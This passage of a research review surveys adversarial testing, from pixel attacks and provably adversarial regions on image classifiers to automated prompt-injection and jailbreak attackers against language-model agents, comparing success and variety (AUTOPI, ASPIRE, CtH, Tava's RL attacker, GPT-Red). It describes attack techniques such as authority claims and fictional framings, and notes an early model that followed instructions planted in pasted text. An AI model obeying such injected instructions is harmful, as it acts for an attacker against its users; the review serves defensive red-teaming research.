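In the targeted test, VGG16 has by far the highest success rate but the smallest vulnerable regions. In the untargeted test, where any wrong class counts, it had both the highest success rate (60.2%) and the largest regions (41.7 pixels). Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by the number of wrong classes an attacker could push a vulnerable image into. This averaged 2.0 for VGG16, 1.6 for ResNet18 and 1.7 for Network in Network, so VGG16's vulnerable pixels are divided among more targets.

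The averaging method may also contribute, because the pixel count covers only successful attacks. A classifier that fails on many borderline cases will have many successful attacks with just a few pixels each, which lowers the average. The last row of the table avoids this by multiplying the first two rows, which counts each failed attack as zero pixels. VGG16 is again the worst by that measure. A tester who reports the size of failing regions should say whether the average includes failed attacks.

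The positions of the pixels are also useful. In the untargeted test of ResNet18, 60.6% of the successfully attacked images had at least one vulnerable pixel in the background. Changing a background pixel could make the classifier mistake a ship for a plane, perhaps because the sky appears behind both. The One-Pixel Attack would reveal fewer of these, since its runs often settled on pixels in the object being classified.

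Zhao and colleagues then attacked a ResNet18 adversarially trained with PGD. The share of broken images fell from 28.4% to 14.0%, but the images that still broke had 29.0 vulnerable pixels on average, not much below the original 37.3. The share of vulnerable pixels in the background rose from 29.2% to 49.2%. The success rate alone would show that the training helped, but not that the remaining weaknesses were more often in the background.

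### Training a generator

Evolutionary search has to start again for every image. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) instead trained a neural network to produce the adversarial changes. They worked with universal perturbations, patterns that change a classifier's answer on most images they are added to. Earlier methods found one such pattern at a time, and repeated runs gave patterns that looked very similar.

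The generator in NAG turns ten random numbers into a pattern that changes each pixel value by at most ten brightness steps. The classifier under attack stays fixed, and training adjusts only the generator, to reduce the loss

L = L_f + λ · L_d

The first part rewards patterns that fool the classifier:

L_f = −ln(1 − q_c)

where q_c is the probability that the classifier still gives its original answer after the change. The second part rewards variety:

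L_d = −Σ_n D( f(x_n + δ_n), f(x_n + δ_n′) )

Here δ_n and δ_n′ are two patterns from the same batch, x_n is an image, f gives the classifier's probability for each class, and D is cosine distance. The generator therefore does better if two patterns push the same image towards different wrong answers.

Once the generator is trained, each new pattern takes only one pass through it, so producing a thousand more takes almost no extra computation. On the VGG-F classifier, the patterns changed the classifier's answer on 94.1% of images, about the same as the 93.7% of an earlier method. The new answers were more varied than with the earlier method. It took 257 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to account for 95% of them, compared with 173 before.

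Mopuri and colleagues also varied the weight λ in an attack on the network ResNet-50.

| λ | Images fooled | Classes that make up 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Giving more weight to variety produced more classes but fewer successes. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added 62 classes and lowered the success rate by only 2.4 percentage points. The next increase added only 33 more classes and lowered the success rate by another 10.4 points.

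The training loss directly rewards different answers, so the number of classes is not independent evidence of variety. Two patterns could exploit the same weakness and still lead to different labels. The diversity term also has the usual drawback of a mean pairwise distance, which is that it rises little once there are several types of pattern. If a generator produces k equally common types, and any two push an image towards completely different answers, the average distance is about 1 − 1/k. That is 0.5 for two types, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Going from ten types to a hundred adds only 0.09, so training does little to push the generator towards rare types.

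### Growing a region around known attacks

However many examples a generator produces, each one is a separate point, and the inputs between them may be safe. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, use a verifier to build a box in which every input is adversarial. Their method, PARADE, has three main steps:

1. Run ordinary attacks to collect many adversarial examples with the same wrong label, and fit a box around them. In the experiments on pixel changes, Dimitrov and colleagues ran 5,000 attacks for this purpose. The box may still contain inputs that the classifier gets right.
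2. Run a verifier on the box. It returns a linear function L(x) that is never higher than the wrong label's lead over its closest rival. If L is at least 0 throughout the box, every input in it is adversarial, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, shrink the box enough to remove part of the shortfall, keeping the total width of its sides as large as possible, and return to step 2.

For example, if L falls to −10 somewhere in the box and the tester has chosen to keep 65% of the shortfall, L only has to stay above −6.5 in the next box. Requiring L to stay above 0 from the start would throw away inputs that the verifier could later prove adversarial, because its bounds are loose on a large box and usually get tighter as the box shrinks.

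*Generating provably robust adversarial examples* (Dimitrov, 2022) also describes an optional last step that replaces the box with a many-sided shape that fits the adversarial area more closely. This gives a larger region but can be slow. On one MNIST network, it raised the average time from 15 minutes to 94.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested PARADE on five networks and found a region of more than 1,000 adversarial images in 193 of the 194 cases where ordinary attacks had succeeded. A simpler method that shrinks all sides of the box by the same amount failed in 53 cases. On the largest network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 62,000 neurons, PARADE took about seven minutes per region, and the median region contained about 10^573 images.

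The region is still a tiny part of the ball. With the ε of 0.008 in that experiment, each value can move by up to two brightness steps in either direction, so the ball holds about 5^3072 images, or 10^2,147. If the figure of 10^573 counts images in the same way, the region covers about one part in 10^1,574 of the ball. All its images also have the same wrong label. The size of the region is therefore not evidence of variety, and a hundred examples from different parts of the ball could expose more failure modes than the whole region does.

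A large region shows that a failure is stable. Stability matters when attacking a classifier defended by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the classifier's most common answer. An isolated adversarial example often stops working once noise moves it. Dimitrov and colleagues took the middle point of each PARADE region and measured how far an image could move from it before the smoothed classifier might change its wrong answer. On average, this distance was two to six times as large as for the individual attacks they started from.

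The proof is also safer than checking a region by sampling. Dimitrov and colleagues built 24 regions of rotated, scaled and sheared digits with an earlier method that relies on random samples. On average, 95.5% of the samples from a region were adversarial. They then sampled the corner of each region closest to the original image, which spanned a tenth of the region's width in each dimension. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half of the samples were adversarial, and in 9 none were. Such a corner makes up only 0.1% of a three-dimensional region's volume, so random samples from the whole region would rarely land there.

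PARADE can also handle these geometric changes. For rotation, scaling and shearing of CIFAR-10 images, it found regions in all 29 cases, taking about 23 minutes per case. A baseline that split the starting region into small boxes and checked each one succeeded only once in a similar time.

PARADE starts from attacks, so it can't find failures that the attacks miss. It also depends on verifiers, which do not yet scale to ImageNet classifiers, according to Dimitrov and colleagues.

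### Enclosing most of the failing inputs

PARADE describes one failing area at a time and does not try to find the rest. To enclose them all, a tester has to compute a preimage, the set of all inputs that lead a network to a given set of outputs. In the driving controller example from *PREMAP* (2024), the preimage of "drive left" is every arrangement of cars that makes the controller drive left. If the output is a forbidden action, the preimage is the set Γ of violating inputs.

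Computing Γ exactly is at least as hard as counting its members, so practical methods find only most of it. PREMAP divides the problem into parts and uses a verifier's linear bounds to find, in each part, a shape that lies wholly inside the preimage. It keeps dividing until the shapes together cover a chosen share of the preimage, which it estimates by random sampling. Proving that the shapes lie wholly inside the preimage takes time.

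*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents RF-ProVe, a method that accepts a small error in return for speed. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and labels each one by whether it belongs to the preimage. It then trains decision trees on random selections of these inputs. Each tree splits the inputs by simple tests such as "is the speed below 0.3?", so each leaf, or end point, corresponds to a box. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every training input belongs to the preimage.

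A box with only a few training inputs may look pure by luck, so RF-ProVe tests it with n new random inputs and accepts it only if all of them belong to the preimage. If less than a share R of the box belongs, the chance of this is below R^n. To keep the chance below δ, the method sets

n = ln(δ) / ln(R)

With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, the test uses 1,379 inputs per box. A box that passes is at least 99.5% pure, with 99.9% confidence. On an aerospace control task called Dubinsrejoin, 3.43% of the enclosed volume was wrong without the test and 0.3% with it.

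The table compares several methods on Dubinsrejoin and on VCAS, a group of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Every method except the exact one had a target coverage of 90%. "Single tree" is an earlier method that builds one decision tree instead of many.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
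| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | Single tree | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | Single tree | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On the harder task, RF-ProVe was the only method to reach the target, and it was also the fastest. It needed far fewer boxes, 136 compared with 4,929, which is few enough for an engineer to inspect. Each box is a list of ranges for speed, position and so on.

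The guarantee limits the risk that a box is less than 99.5% pure to 0.1%, but only for each box separately. With 136 boxes, the chance that at least one is less pure than that could be as high as 13%. Testing each box with about 2,360 inputs would bring the combined risk down to 0.1%. RF-ProVe also skips the new test if a box already contains n training inputs, but these are not an independent check because the tree chose the box for being pure on them. Even a box that is 99.5% pure could have all its errors in one corner, like the regions of digits that Dimitrov and colleagues examined.

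Marzari and colleagues also prove a theorem about coverage, but its conditions require far more data than they used. Even for a network with two inputs, trees as deep as those in the experiments would need more than 1.4 million training inputs instead of 20,000. The coverage figures in the table are therefore estimates from random samples, and 90.1% is too close to the 90% target to be sure that the true figure exceeds it.

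These tests also enclosed the inputs that lead to an ordinary action, such as a particular piece of advice to a pilot, and such sets can be large. If failures are as rare as classifier A's, however, 20,000 random inputs will usually contain none for the trees to learn from, though a gradient attack might find one easily. A gradient attack can also miss failures that random sampling would find, because it explores only the neighbourhood of its current point. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces PGD with a random-tree search when looking for counterexamples to train on. A careful tester would use both kinds of search.

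The number of input variables also limits RF-ProVe. On artificial problems with up to 30 input variables, it kept coverage above 75% and error below 5%, using a looser test of 200 new inputs per box. Marzari and colleagues left out images, arguing that a box of pixel ranges has no clear meaning for safety. Boxes would also be hard to fit in thousands of dimensions, because each box from a tree of depth 5 can limit at most five of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

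Methods that split on neurons work better on images. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extended PREMAP to convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and applied it to patch attacks, which can change a small area of a picture in any way. In these tests the method encloses images that the classifier gets right. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) does the same for small changes to a whole image and reaches its target of 75% coverage for changes of up to 0.08 in each pixel value. All the failures lie outside the enclosed region, but safe images can lie there too, so a tester still has to search for the adversarial examples.

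Boxes, which specify a range of values for each input, don't work for text because there is no range of values between two sentences. Testers of language-model agents can still find different attacks by restarting the search or penalising attacks similar to those already found, and some guide the search with a list of known attack techniques.

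## Do attacks on language-model agents trade success for variety?

A tester with a fixed number of attempts can improve an attack that nearly works, which should break more scenarios, or try new kinds of attack, which should reveal more ways of breaking them. Several studies from 2026 measured both outcomes, some for prompt injections against agents and some for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give answers its developer has forbidden. Only some of the studies found a trade-off between success and variety.

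### Why a search for success repeats itself

Suppose an attacker knows two techniques. X works 30% of the time and Y works 20% of the time. The attacker starts by using each for half of its attempts, and after every round it sets each technique's share in proportion to its successes. The ratio of X to Y then grows by half each round, and after ten rounds X makes up 98% of the attempts. Because the reward doesn't penalize lost variety, the attacker has given up nearly all of it to raise its overall success rate only from 25% to just under 30%.

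Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, can have the same effect. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker with a common method called group-relative policy optimization. The attacker writes 16 attacks for the same forbidden request, and each earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each attack more or less likely according to its "advantage":

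A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is the attack's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If three of the four successes use technique X and one uses Y, X gets three times as much reinforcement as Y, even if Y is more surprising. If all 16 succeed with the same technique, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't encourage the attacker to try anything else.

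Damianakis and Psounis report that other attackers have also narrowed to a few kinds of attack. RL-Hammer, which also uses reinforcement learning, tends to converge on one pattern. PIMiner builds a library of seven strategies before it attacks, and two of them supply about 80% of the examples it works from.

An earlier remedy, quality-diversity search, makes attacks compete only with others of the same kind. Samvelyan and colleagues applied it to chatbots in 2024 with Rainbow Teaming, which looks for a working prompt for every cell in a grid of harm types and attack styles. With ten harms and ten styles, a very successful prompt can replace others in its own cell but not in the other 99. However, the grid rewards only the differences its designers thought of. Rainbow Teaming also did poorly against a newer model, GPT-5.2, in the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

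### Refining one attack or sweeping a catalogue

Damianakis and Psounis used their attacker, AUTOPI, to compare the two ways of allocating attempts. They ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents that handle tasks such as banking and travel booking. Each of its 949 scenarios combines a user's request with a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to send someone a phishing link. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model.

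Both searches begin with the seed, an injection that comes with the benchmark and breaks 10.4% of the scenarios by itself. The first search keeps rewriting the seed, guided by a judge model's diagnosis of each failure. The second sweeps the PIATLAS catalogue. It writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, then tries three new versions of each one that failed. The sweep makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario, including the seed.

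With 529 attempts each, rewriting the seed broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques, and the sweep broke 42.9% using 31. About 99% of the successful rewrites still used at least one of the seed's techniques. All 20 of the rewriting techniques had appeared by attempt 100. The sweep had produced 24 techniques by then and produced seven more in the remaining attempts.

The table also includes two attackers trained beforehand. PIMiner built its strategy library on AgentDojo, against the same model. CtH ("Climbing the Hill") trained with reinforcement learning against a series of increasingly robust targets. In the runs that measured the share of scenarios broken, neither used more computation than the full sweep, even counting training. But their technique counts come from longer runs of up to 100 attempts per scenario.

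| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques, all successes | Techniques, 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 10.4% | 5 | 5.0 |
| Sweep without new versions | 24.4% | 26 | 21.3 |
| Full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| Rewriting the seed | 67.0% | 20 | 14.9 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |

CtH was by far the most successful. It broke 42.6% of scenarios on the first attempt, almost as many as the sweep broke with 529 attempts at each. But over 99% of its successes included a claim to some kind of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent had an obligation to act. In the full sweep, no technique appeared in more than 72% of the successes.

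The last three attackers in the table all aim for success. They broke 57% to 84% of scenarios, but each used 20 to 22 techniques, and a higher success rate did not mean fewer techniques overall. The number of techniques differs more in equal samples of 98 successes, where PIMiner, the least successful of the three, used the most.

The sweep also never succeeded with three of the catalogue's 34 techniques, but each of those worked for PIMiner, CtH or a fourth attacker called AutoDojo. The combined results show that Qwen3.6-35B is vulnerable to every technique in the catalogue in at least one scenario, which no single attacker's results could have shown.

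### What the technique counts leave out

These technique counts are all probably too low. Damianakis and Psounis count only the first success in each scenario, so techniques tried late, such as most forms of obfuscation in AUTOPI, have little chance of being credited. In the full sweep, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques had no successes, and some of those may have had none only because they were tried late.

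The undercount is probably larger for the sweep than for the rewritten seed, because a sweep that continues past its first success tries new techniques, while further rewrites mostly reuse the seed's. If so, the true gap between the two searches is wider than 11 techniques. AUTOPI can also run until it has used all its attempts, which would settle the question, but Damianakis and Psounis stopped at the first success to save computation.

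The sweep does less well on the embedding measures, which guard against circular scoring by PIATLAS. With one encoder, its successes had a Vendi score of 9.7, the same as PIMiner's. With the other, PIMiner's successes were the most varied, and the mean distances for the rewritten seed, CtH and the sweep all fell between 0.48 and 0.50. On that encoder alone, there was hardly any trade-off between success and variety in choosing between the sweep and the rewrites.

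Part of the explanation is that the sweep also starts with the seed, whose 98 successes all come from one template and make up about a quarter of the sweep's roughly 400. Damianakis and Psounis therefore repeated the comparison on the scenarios that the seed does not break. With both encoders, the sweep's successes were then more varied than those of PIMiner, CtH and AutoDojo. Samples of 132 successes contained 26.0 techniques for the sweep, 20.8 for PIMiner and 17.1 for CtH, even though each of the sweep's injections combines fewer techniques than a rival's.

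Too few attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, to rank the attackers. Damianakis and Psounis tried 97 scenarios, of which each attacker broke between four and six. They report that AUTOPI had a success rate 20% to 50% higher than its rivals, based on six broken scenarios against five or four. They also report that it covered 25% to 400% more of the six PIATLAS classes, based on five classes against four, two or one. The seed alone broke four scenarios, so the sweep added only two. One more lucky attempt by a rival could have changed the order.

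### Combining exploration and refinement

He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested the same choice with ASPIRE, a system that also decides what harm to attempt. ASPIRE first studies an agent's tools and data sources and graphs the routes by which planted text could lead to a harmful action. Two language-model "experts" then propose tests. The Explore expert looks for untested harms and routes. The Exploit expert repeats confirmed attacks, repairs attacks that nearly worked, and checks whether attacks work elsewhere. After each round, the system updates the graph with the results.

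He and colleagues count each combination of a consequence, an injection method and an injection location as a unique vulnerability. An unauthorised email caused by a calendar entry is therefore a different vulnerability from the same email caused by a document. They ran ASPIRE on the AgentDojo environments with each expert alone and with both together.

| Experts | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
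|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The first two rows show a very uneven trade between success and variety. The Exploit expert gained 5.5 percentage points of success but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. It could use only the ideas from the initial study of the agent, so it could not reach harms that those ideas didn't cover.

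Using both experts together gave the highest success rate and found the most vulnerabilities, so there was no trade between success and variety. He and colleagues attribute this to one expert finding openings and the other turning them into successful attacks. The number of tests may also have helped. Each expert proposes up to eight tests per round, so a run with two experts can include twice as many as a run with one. More tests would tend to raise the count of unique vulnerabilities but would not obviously raise the share of tests that succeed. The higher success rate is therefore better evidence than the higher count that the experts help each other.

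ASPIRE's percentages are not comparable with AUTOPI's. AUTOPI's figure is the share of fixed scenarios that it breaks at least once in hundreds of attempts, while ASPIRE's is the share of individual tests that succeed. ASPIRE also chooses its own goals and writes the user's harmless request as well as the injection, so it can raise its success rate by choosing easier tests.

He and colleagues also ran ASPIRE against agents with added defences, and the defences ranked differently by attack success rate than by unique vulnerabilities removed. A detector called PI-Guard lowered the success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while another defence, MELON, lowered it only to 51.0%. But according to Damianakis and Psounis's account of the same experiments, MELON removed 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities and PI-Guard only 12.5%. None of the defences they list reduced the number of injection methods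 that worked at least once.

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) also reports both high success and high variety, in attacks on models that read images and text. Its search builds a tree of attack strategies. It refines a strategy at most twice, and only if the strategy's success rate is above a threshold. Otherwise it invents a new one. The threshold falls as the tree grows. TreeTeaming had the highest success rate on 11 of 12 models, and its strategies were more varied than all the earlier public ones combined. The limit on refinement may prevent the search from repeating itself. However, most of the rival attacks use a single hand-made strategy, so the comparison does not show whether TreeTeaming would have succeeded more often if it had explored less.

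### What happens to variety during training

Tava tracked how varied the jailbreaks from an attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, were throughout its training. The target was a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, which was also trained to resist the attacks. The attacker's instructions contained no strategies or examples, so it had to come up with its own.

After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 forbidden requests. Tava measured the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same request and divided it by the distance for the untrained attacker. This ratio, called Attack Diversity Retention, is 1 if the attacks are as varied as they were at the start. Success was the share of requests for which the first attack worked against the untrained target. The table gives the results for three complete training runs.

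| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success after 4 rounds | 42% | 4% | 35% |
| Diversity retained after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Success after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Diversity retained after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

By the end, all three attackers had lost between 37% and 39% of their variety and had become far more successful. But in two of the runs variety rose first, to 1.41 after one update in run 1 and to 1.66 after two updates in run 2. In run 1, variety stayed at or above its original level for the first four rounds, while the success rate rose tenfold. One possible reason is that the untrained attacker almost never succeeded, so it had no winning technique to repeat until training had moved it away from its usual phrasing.

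Some of the later loss comes from attack length. Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, and the average length roughly doubled in runs 1 and 3. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ratios were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so roughly a fifth of the apparent loss disappeared. Lengths still differed within the longest group, so the effect of length could be larger.

The types of successful attack also changed during training. Tava sorted them into seven families by comparing their embeddings with short descriptions. Requests for a different output format, such as a list or a translation, made up 65% of the untrained attacker's 20 successes but 16% of successes near the end of training. Fictional and hypothetical framings rose from none to 63%.

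The runs did not all narrow in the same way. In the last update of run 1, one family accounted for 79% of the successes. In run 3, the spread had fallen by about as much, but four families each had between 17% and 32% of the successes, so the ratio alone would not distinguish the two cases. Run 3 shows that an attacker can keep several strategies and still write more similar attacks within each one.

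These three runs are limited evidence because they share the same 26 requests. Tava also stopped them after seeing the ratio fall below the study's threshold of 0.75 in all three, which could exaggerate the final drop. No comparison run used an unchanging target, so the experiment doesn't show whether training the target contributed to the narrowing. The attacks were single messages to a chatbot, whereas an agent that uses tools might give an attacker more ways to succeed.

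Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026). They used the same type of reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to attack chatbots for a range of goals. The best version had an 85% success rate on the goals it had trained on, compared with 34% for the untrained model. Among versions trained against different targets, the more successful ones also produced more varied successful attacks.

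The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained versions, but this loss of variety was small for such a large gain in success.

The instructions given to Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker probably explain much of the difference from Tava's experiment. For each prompt, they included a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise it. Another model had prepared about 100 examples and 20 disguises for each goal, enough for about 2,000 combinations. The attacker usually followed these suggestions, so it produced varied attacks without having to discover the variations itself.

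The link between variety and success could also come from how they measured variety. They compared only successful attacks, and a better attacker succeeds with more of the suggested examples and disguises, so its successes will look more varied even if it has learned nothing about variety. Masking the goals, as Damianakis and Psounis did, would have removed part of this effect.

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried rewarding variety directly, by penalising attacks that resembled those of the untrained model. In one setup, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on the training goals but more often on new ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than even the untrained model's. In the setup that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. They weighted success and variety equally and lacked the computing resources to try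 other weights, so a smaller reward for variety might have worked.

### How developers seek variety

OpenAI saw the same narrowing in its own red teaming. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker the company trained with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. The attacker earns a reward for a successful prompt injection, and the models it attacks earn one for resisting while completing their original task. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies.

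They addressed this by training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to find out what each one is vulnerable to. In one experiment, they trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its target.

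An attacker could adapt to different defenders but have only one attack for each. It would do well in this experiment but would show a tester only one weakness of each model. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red also varies its attacks within the same training environment, but they base this on reading examples and don't report a coverage or spread score that would allow a comparison with AUTOPI or CtH.

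Defenders that keep learning may also encourage variety over time rather than at any one moment. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip whenever a defender learned to resist a strategy, then recover as the attacker found another. They also found that attackers trained against a defender that did not learn were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. But a learning defender does not seem to be enough, since Tava's target also learned and the attacker's spread still fell.

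GPT-Red broke more scenarios than human red-teamers in a set from a public competition. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find whole classes of attack that GPT-Red never considers. A higher success rate on fixed scenarios doesn't rule that out.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards novelty more directly. In Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the red-teaming system earns its reward for finding new manipulation techniques, not for rewording old ones. This should prevent the simplest way of gaming a diversity reward, rephrasing the same attack. But Google has published neither its list of techniques nor any coverage figures, so outsiders can't judge how varied the attacks are or whether the reward lowered the success rate.

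Damianakis and Psounis also cite a result from Google's report that shows the benefit of concentrating on one technique. With 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios. An attacker restricted to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, broke 64%. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently did not make full use of it. A search that tries many techniques may therefore show that one of them works without showing how often it would work.

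### When the trade appears

The trade depends first on having a strong attack to start from, because each attempt at a new technique then replaces one that would probably have succeeded. Without a strong attack, trying new techniques loses few successes. Damianakis and Psounis also ran AUTOPI on IPI Arena, a second benchmark, where the seed from AgentDojo broke none of the 41 scenarios. There the sweep did slightly better than rewriting that seed on both success and variety. With 529 attempts per scenario, the sweep broke 14 scenarios and the rewrites broke 12. In samples of eight successes, the sweep showed 8.8 techniques and the rewrites 7.4.

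The trade-off also depends on whether one family of techniques can break most of the scenarios. On AgentDojo, the sweep and the rewritten seed together broke 70.6% of the scenarios, only 2.4 percentage points more than the rewrites alone broke in their longest run, although the sweep raised the number of techniques from 20 to 32. The rewritten seed failed on only about two dozen of the roughly 400 scenarios that the sweep broke. If the seed's techniques had failed on more scenarios that other techniques could break, a more varied search would also have been more successful.

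During training, an attacker seems to lose variety as it gains success once it has found something that works and has no reason to look further. That would explain why Tava's first run became more successful for several rounds without losing variety. It also fits the results of Padmakumar and colleagues, whose attacker received new suggestions with every prompt, and those of Wallace and colleagues, whose attacker faced many different defenders. No experiment has yet changed one of these causes while keeping the model, the goals and the measure of variety the same.

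A longer search of the same kind can improve both success and variety. When AUTOPI added new versions of failed injections to its sweep, the number of attempts per scenario rose from 133 to 529, the share of scenarios broken rose from 24.4% to 42.9%, and the number of techniques rose from 26 to 31. The trade-off applies when the number of attempts is fixed, so a tester who can run more may not have to choose between the two.

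The clearest evidence that attacks trade success for variety comes from Qwen3.6-35B, which is fairly easy to break. Against Haiku 5.5, the sweep and the rewritten seed each broke six of the 97 scenarios, with nine techniques for the sweep and five for the rewrites. The sweep's extra variety did not lower its success rate there, but six successes are too few to tell whether the same would hold for other robust models.

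## Do varied adversarial examples make better training data?

Adversarial training updates a model on attacks that defeated it, so that it learns to resist them and, ideally, attacks it has never seen. A common argument for collecting varied attacks is that a model trained on a few similar failures learns to resist only those. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic's system card for the language model Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user had pasted in.

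The effect of variety on training is hard to isolate because a search that finds more varied examples usually also changes their number and their difficulty, meaning how reliably or how badly they make the model fail. Either change could explain a better result. For instance, training on examples that RobOT selected by their effect on the loss produced more robust networks than training on a larger number of examples from ADAPT.

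If the number of examples is fixed, more variety means fewer examples of each kind. Suppose a model has ten equally common failure modes and a developer can use 100 training examples. If ten examples correct a mode, ten of each mode remove all the failures, while 100 of one mode remove only a tenth. But if a mode takes 50 examples to correct, ten of each correct nothing, and the developer would do better to use 50 examples of each of two modes.

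### From points to regions

In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues described counterexample-guided data augmentation, a systematic way to train on failures. They worked on detecting cars in road scenes and added only pictures that the detector got wrong, whereas classical augmentation adds altered copies of training images whether or not the network gets them wrong. They recorded the features of each failure in an "error table", which shows what the failures have in common and helps to generate more of them. The method outperformed classical augmentation, but the comparison mainly tests the effect of difficulty, since the network had failed on every added picture.

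Retraining doesn't guarantee that the network will get even the added examples right. In 2021 Sotoudeh and Thakur showed how to guarantee this with "point repair", which calculates the smallest change to one layer's weights that makes the network correct on a finite list of inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover the inputs between those points, even if the list is long and varied.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's "region repair" corrects every input in a region at once. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small pieces of its input space. If the requirement on the output is a set of linear inequalities, a whole piece is correct if its corners are, so the method only has to repair the corners. Changing the weights would normally move the pieces, so the method uses two copies of the network. One copy decides which neurons are active and stays fixed, while the other computes the output and is repaired.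 The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of input variables, and the experiments used lines and two-dimensional regions.

### Training on enumerated regions

The method of Clement and colleagues lies between these two approaches. It trains on points, but draws them from whole regions of failures. The network it trains is a safety certificate for a controller, such as one that steers a small car or moves a robot arm. The certificate V gives a number to each state of the system, where a state is a list of positions, speeds and so on. If V(x) ≤ 0, the certificate declares x a safe state to start from. Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that x itself breaks no safety rule, and let f(x) be the state one step later. The certificate then has to satisfy two conditions for every x:

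V(x) ≤ 0 ⟹ h(x) ≤ 0

V(x) ≤ 0 ⟹ V(f(x)) ≤ 0

Every certified state is safe, and the controller always moves the system from one certified state to another. A system that starts in a certified state therefore stays safe indefinitely. A counterexample is a certified state that violates either condition.

A certificate that covers almost no states can easily meet both conditions, so Clement and colleagues also measure how much it covers. They simulate 100 steps from each of 100,000 random states, identify the states that stayed safe, and report the share of these that the certificate includes. A safety filter built on the certificate switches to a backup controller whenever the next state would be uncertified, so a certificate that leaves out many safe states causes needless interventions.

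Training repeatedly searches for counterexamples and updates the certificate V on them. When the search has found none for a while, a complete verifier checks V, and training resumes if the verifier finds a counterexample. The earlier method searches with PGD, so the slow verifier has to find any counterexamples that PGD misses and may have to run many times.

Clement and colleagues instead use decision trees, much as RF-ProVe does, to enclose the failing states in boxes, and draw training samples from all the boxes. They check each sample against the two conditions and discard it if it is not a counterexample. A box that contains some good states therefore wastes samples but doesn't add wrong examples to the training data. If the boxes yield too few counterexamples, they also sample around the ones they already have.

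The table compares the two searches. Each figure is the mean of three runs from different random starting weights, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. RoboRacer is a model racing car that has to avoid obstacles.

| Task | Safe states certified, PGD | Safe states certified, enumeration | Seconds, PGD | Seconds, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% ± 0.2 | 97.4% ± 0.4 | 219 ± 39 | 108 ± 32 |
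| Unicycle | 94.3% ± 1.2 | 94.6% ± 0.7 | 5,793 ± 6,569 | 1,287 ± 823 |
| Cart-pole | 45.9% ± 4.7 | 45.0% ± 4.8 | 8,326 ± 1,897 | 1,970 ± 1,058 |
| Robot arm | 49.0% ± 8.3 | 69.9% ± 2.2 | 7,955 ± 10,340 | 1,732 ± 404 |
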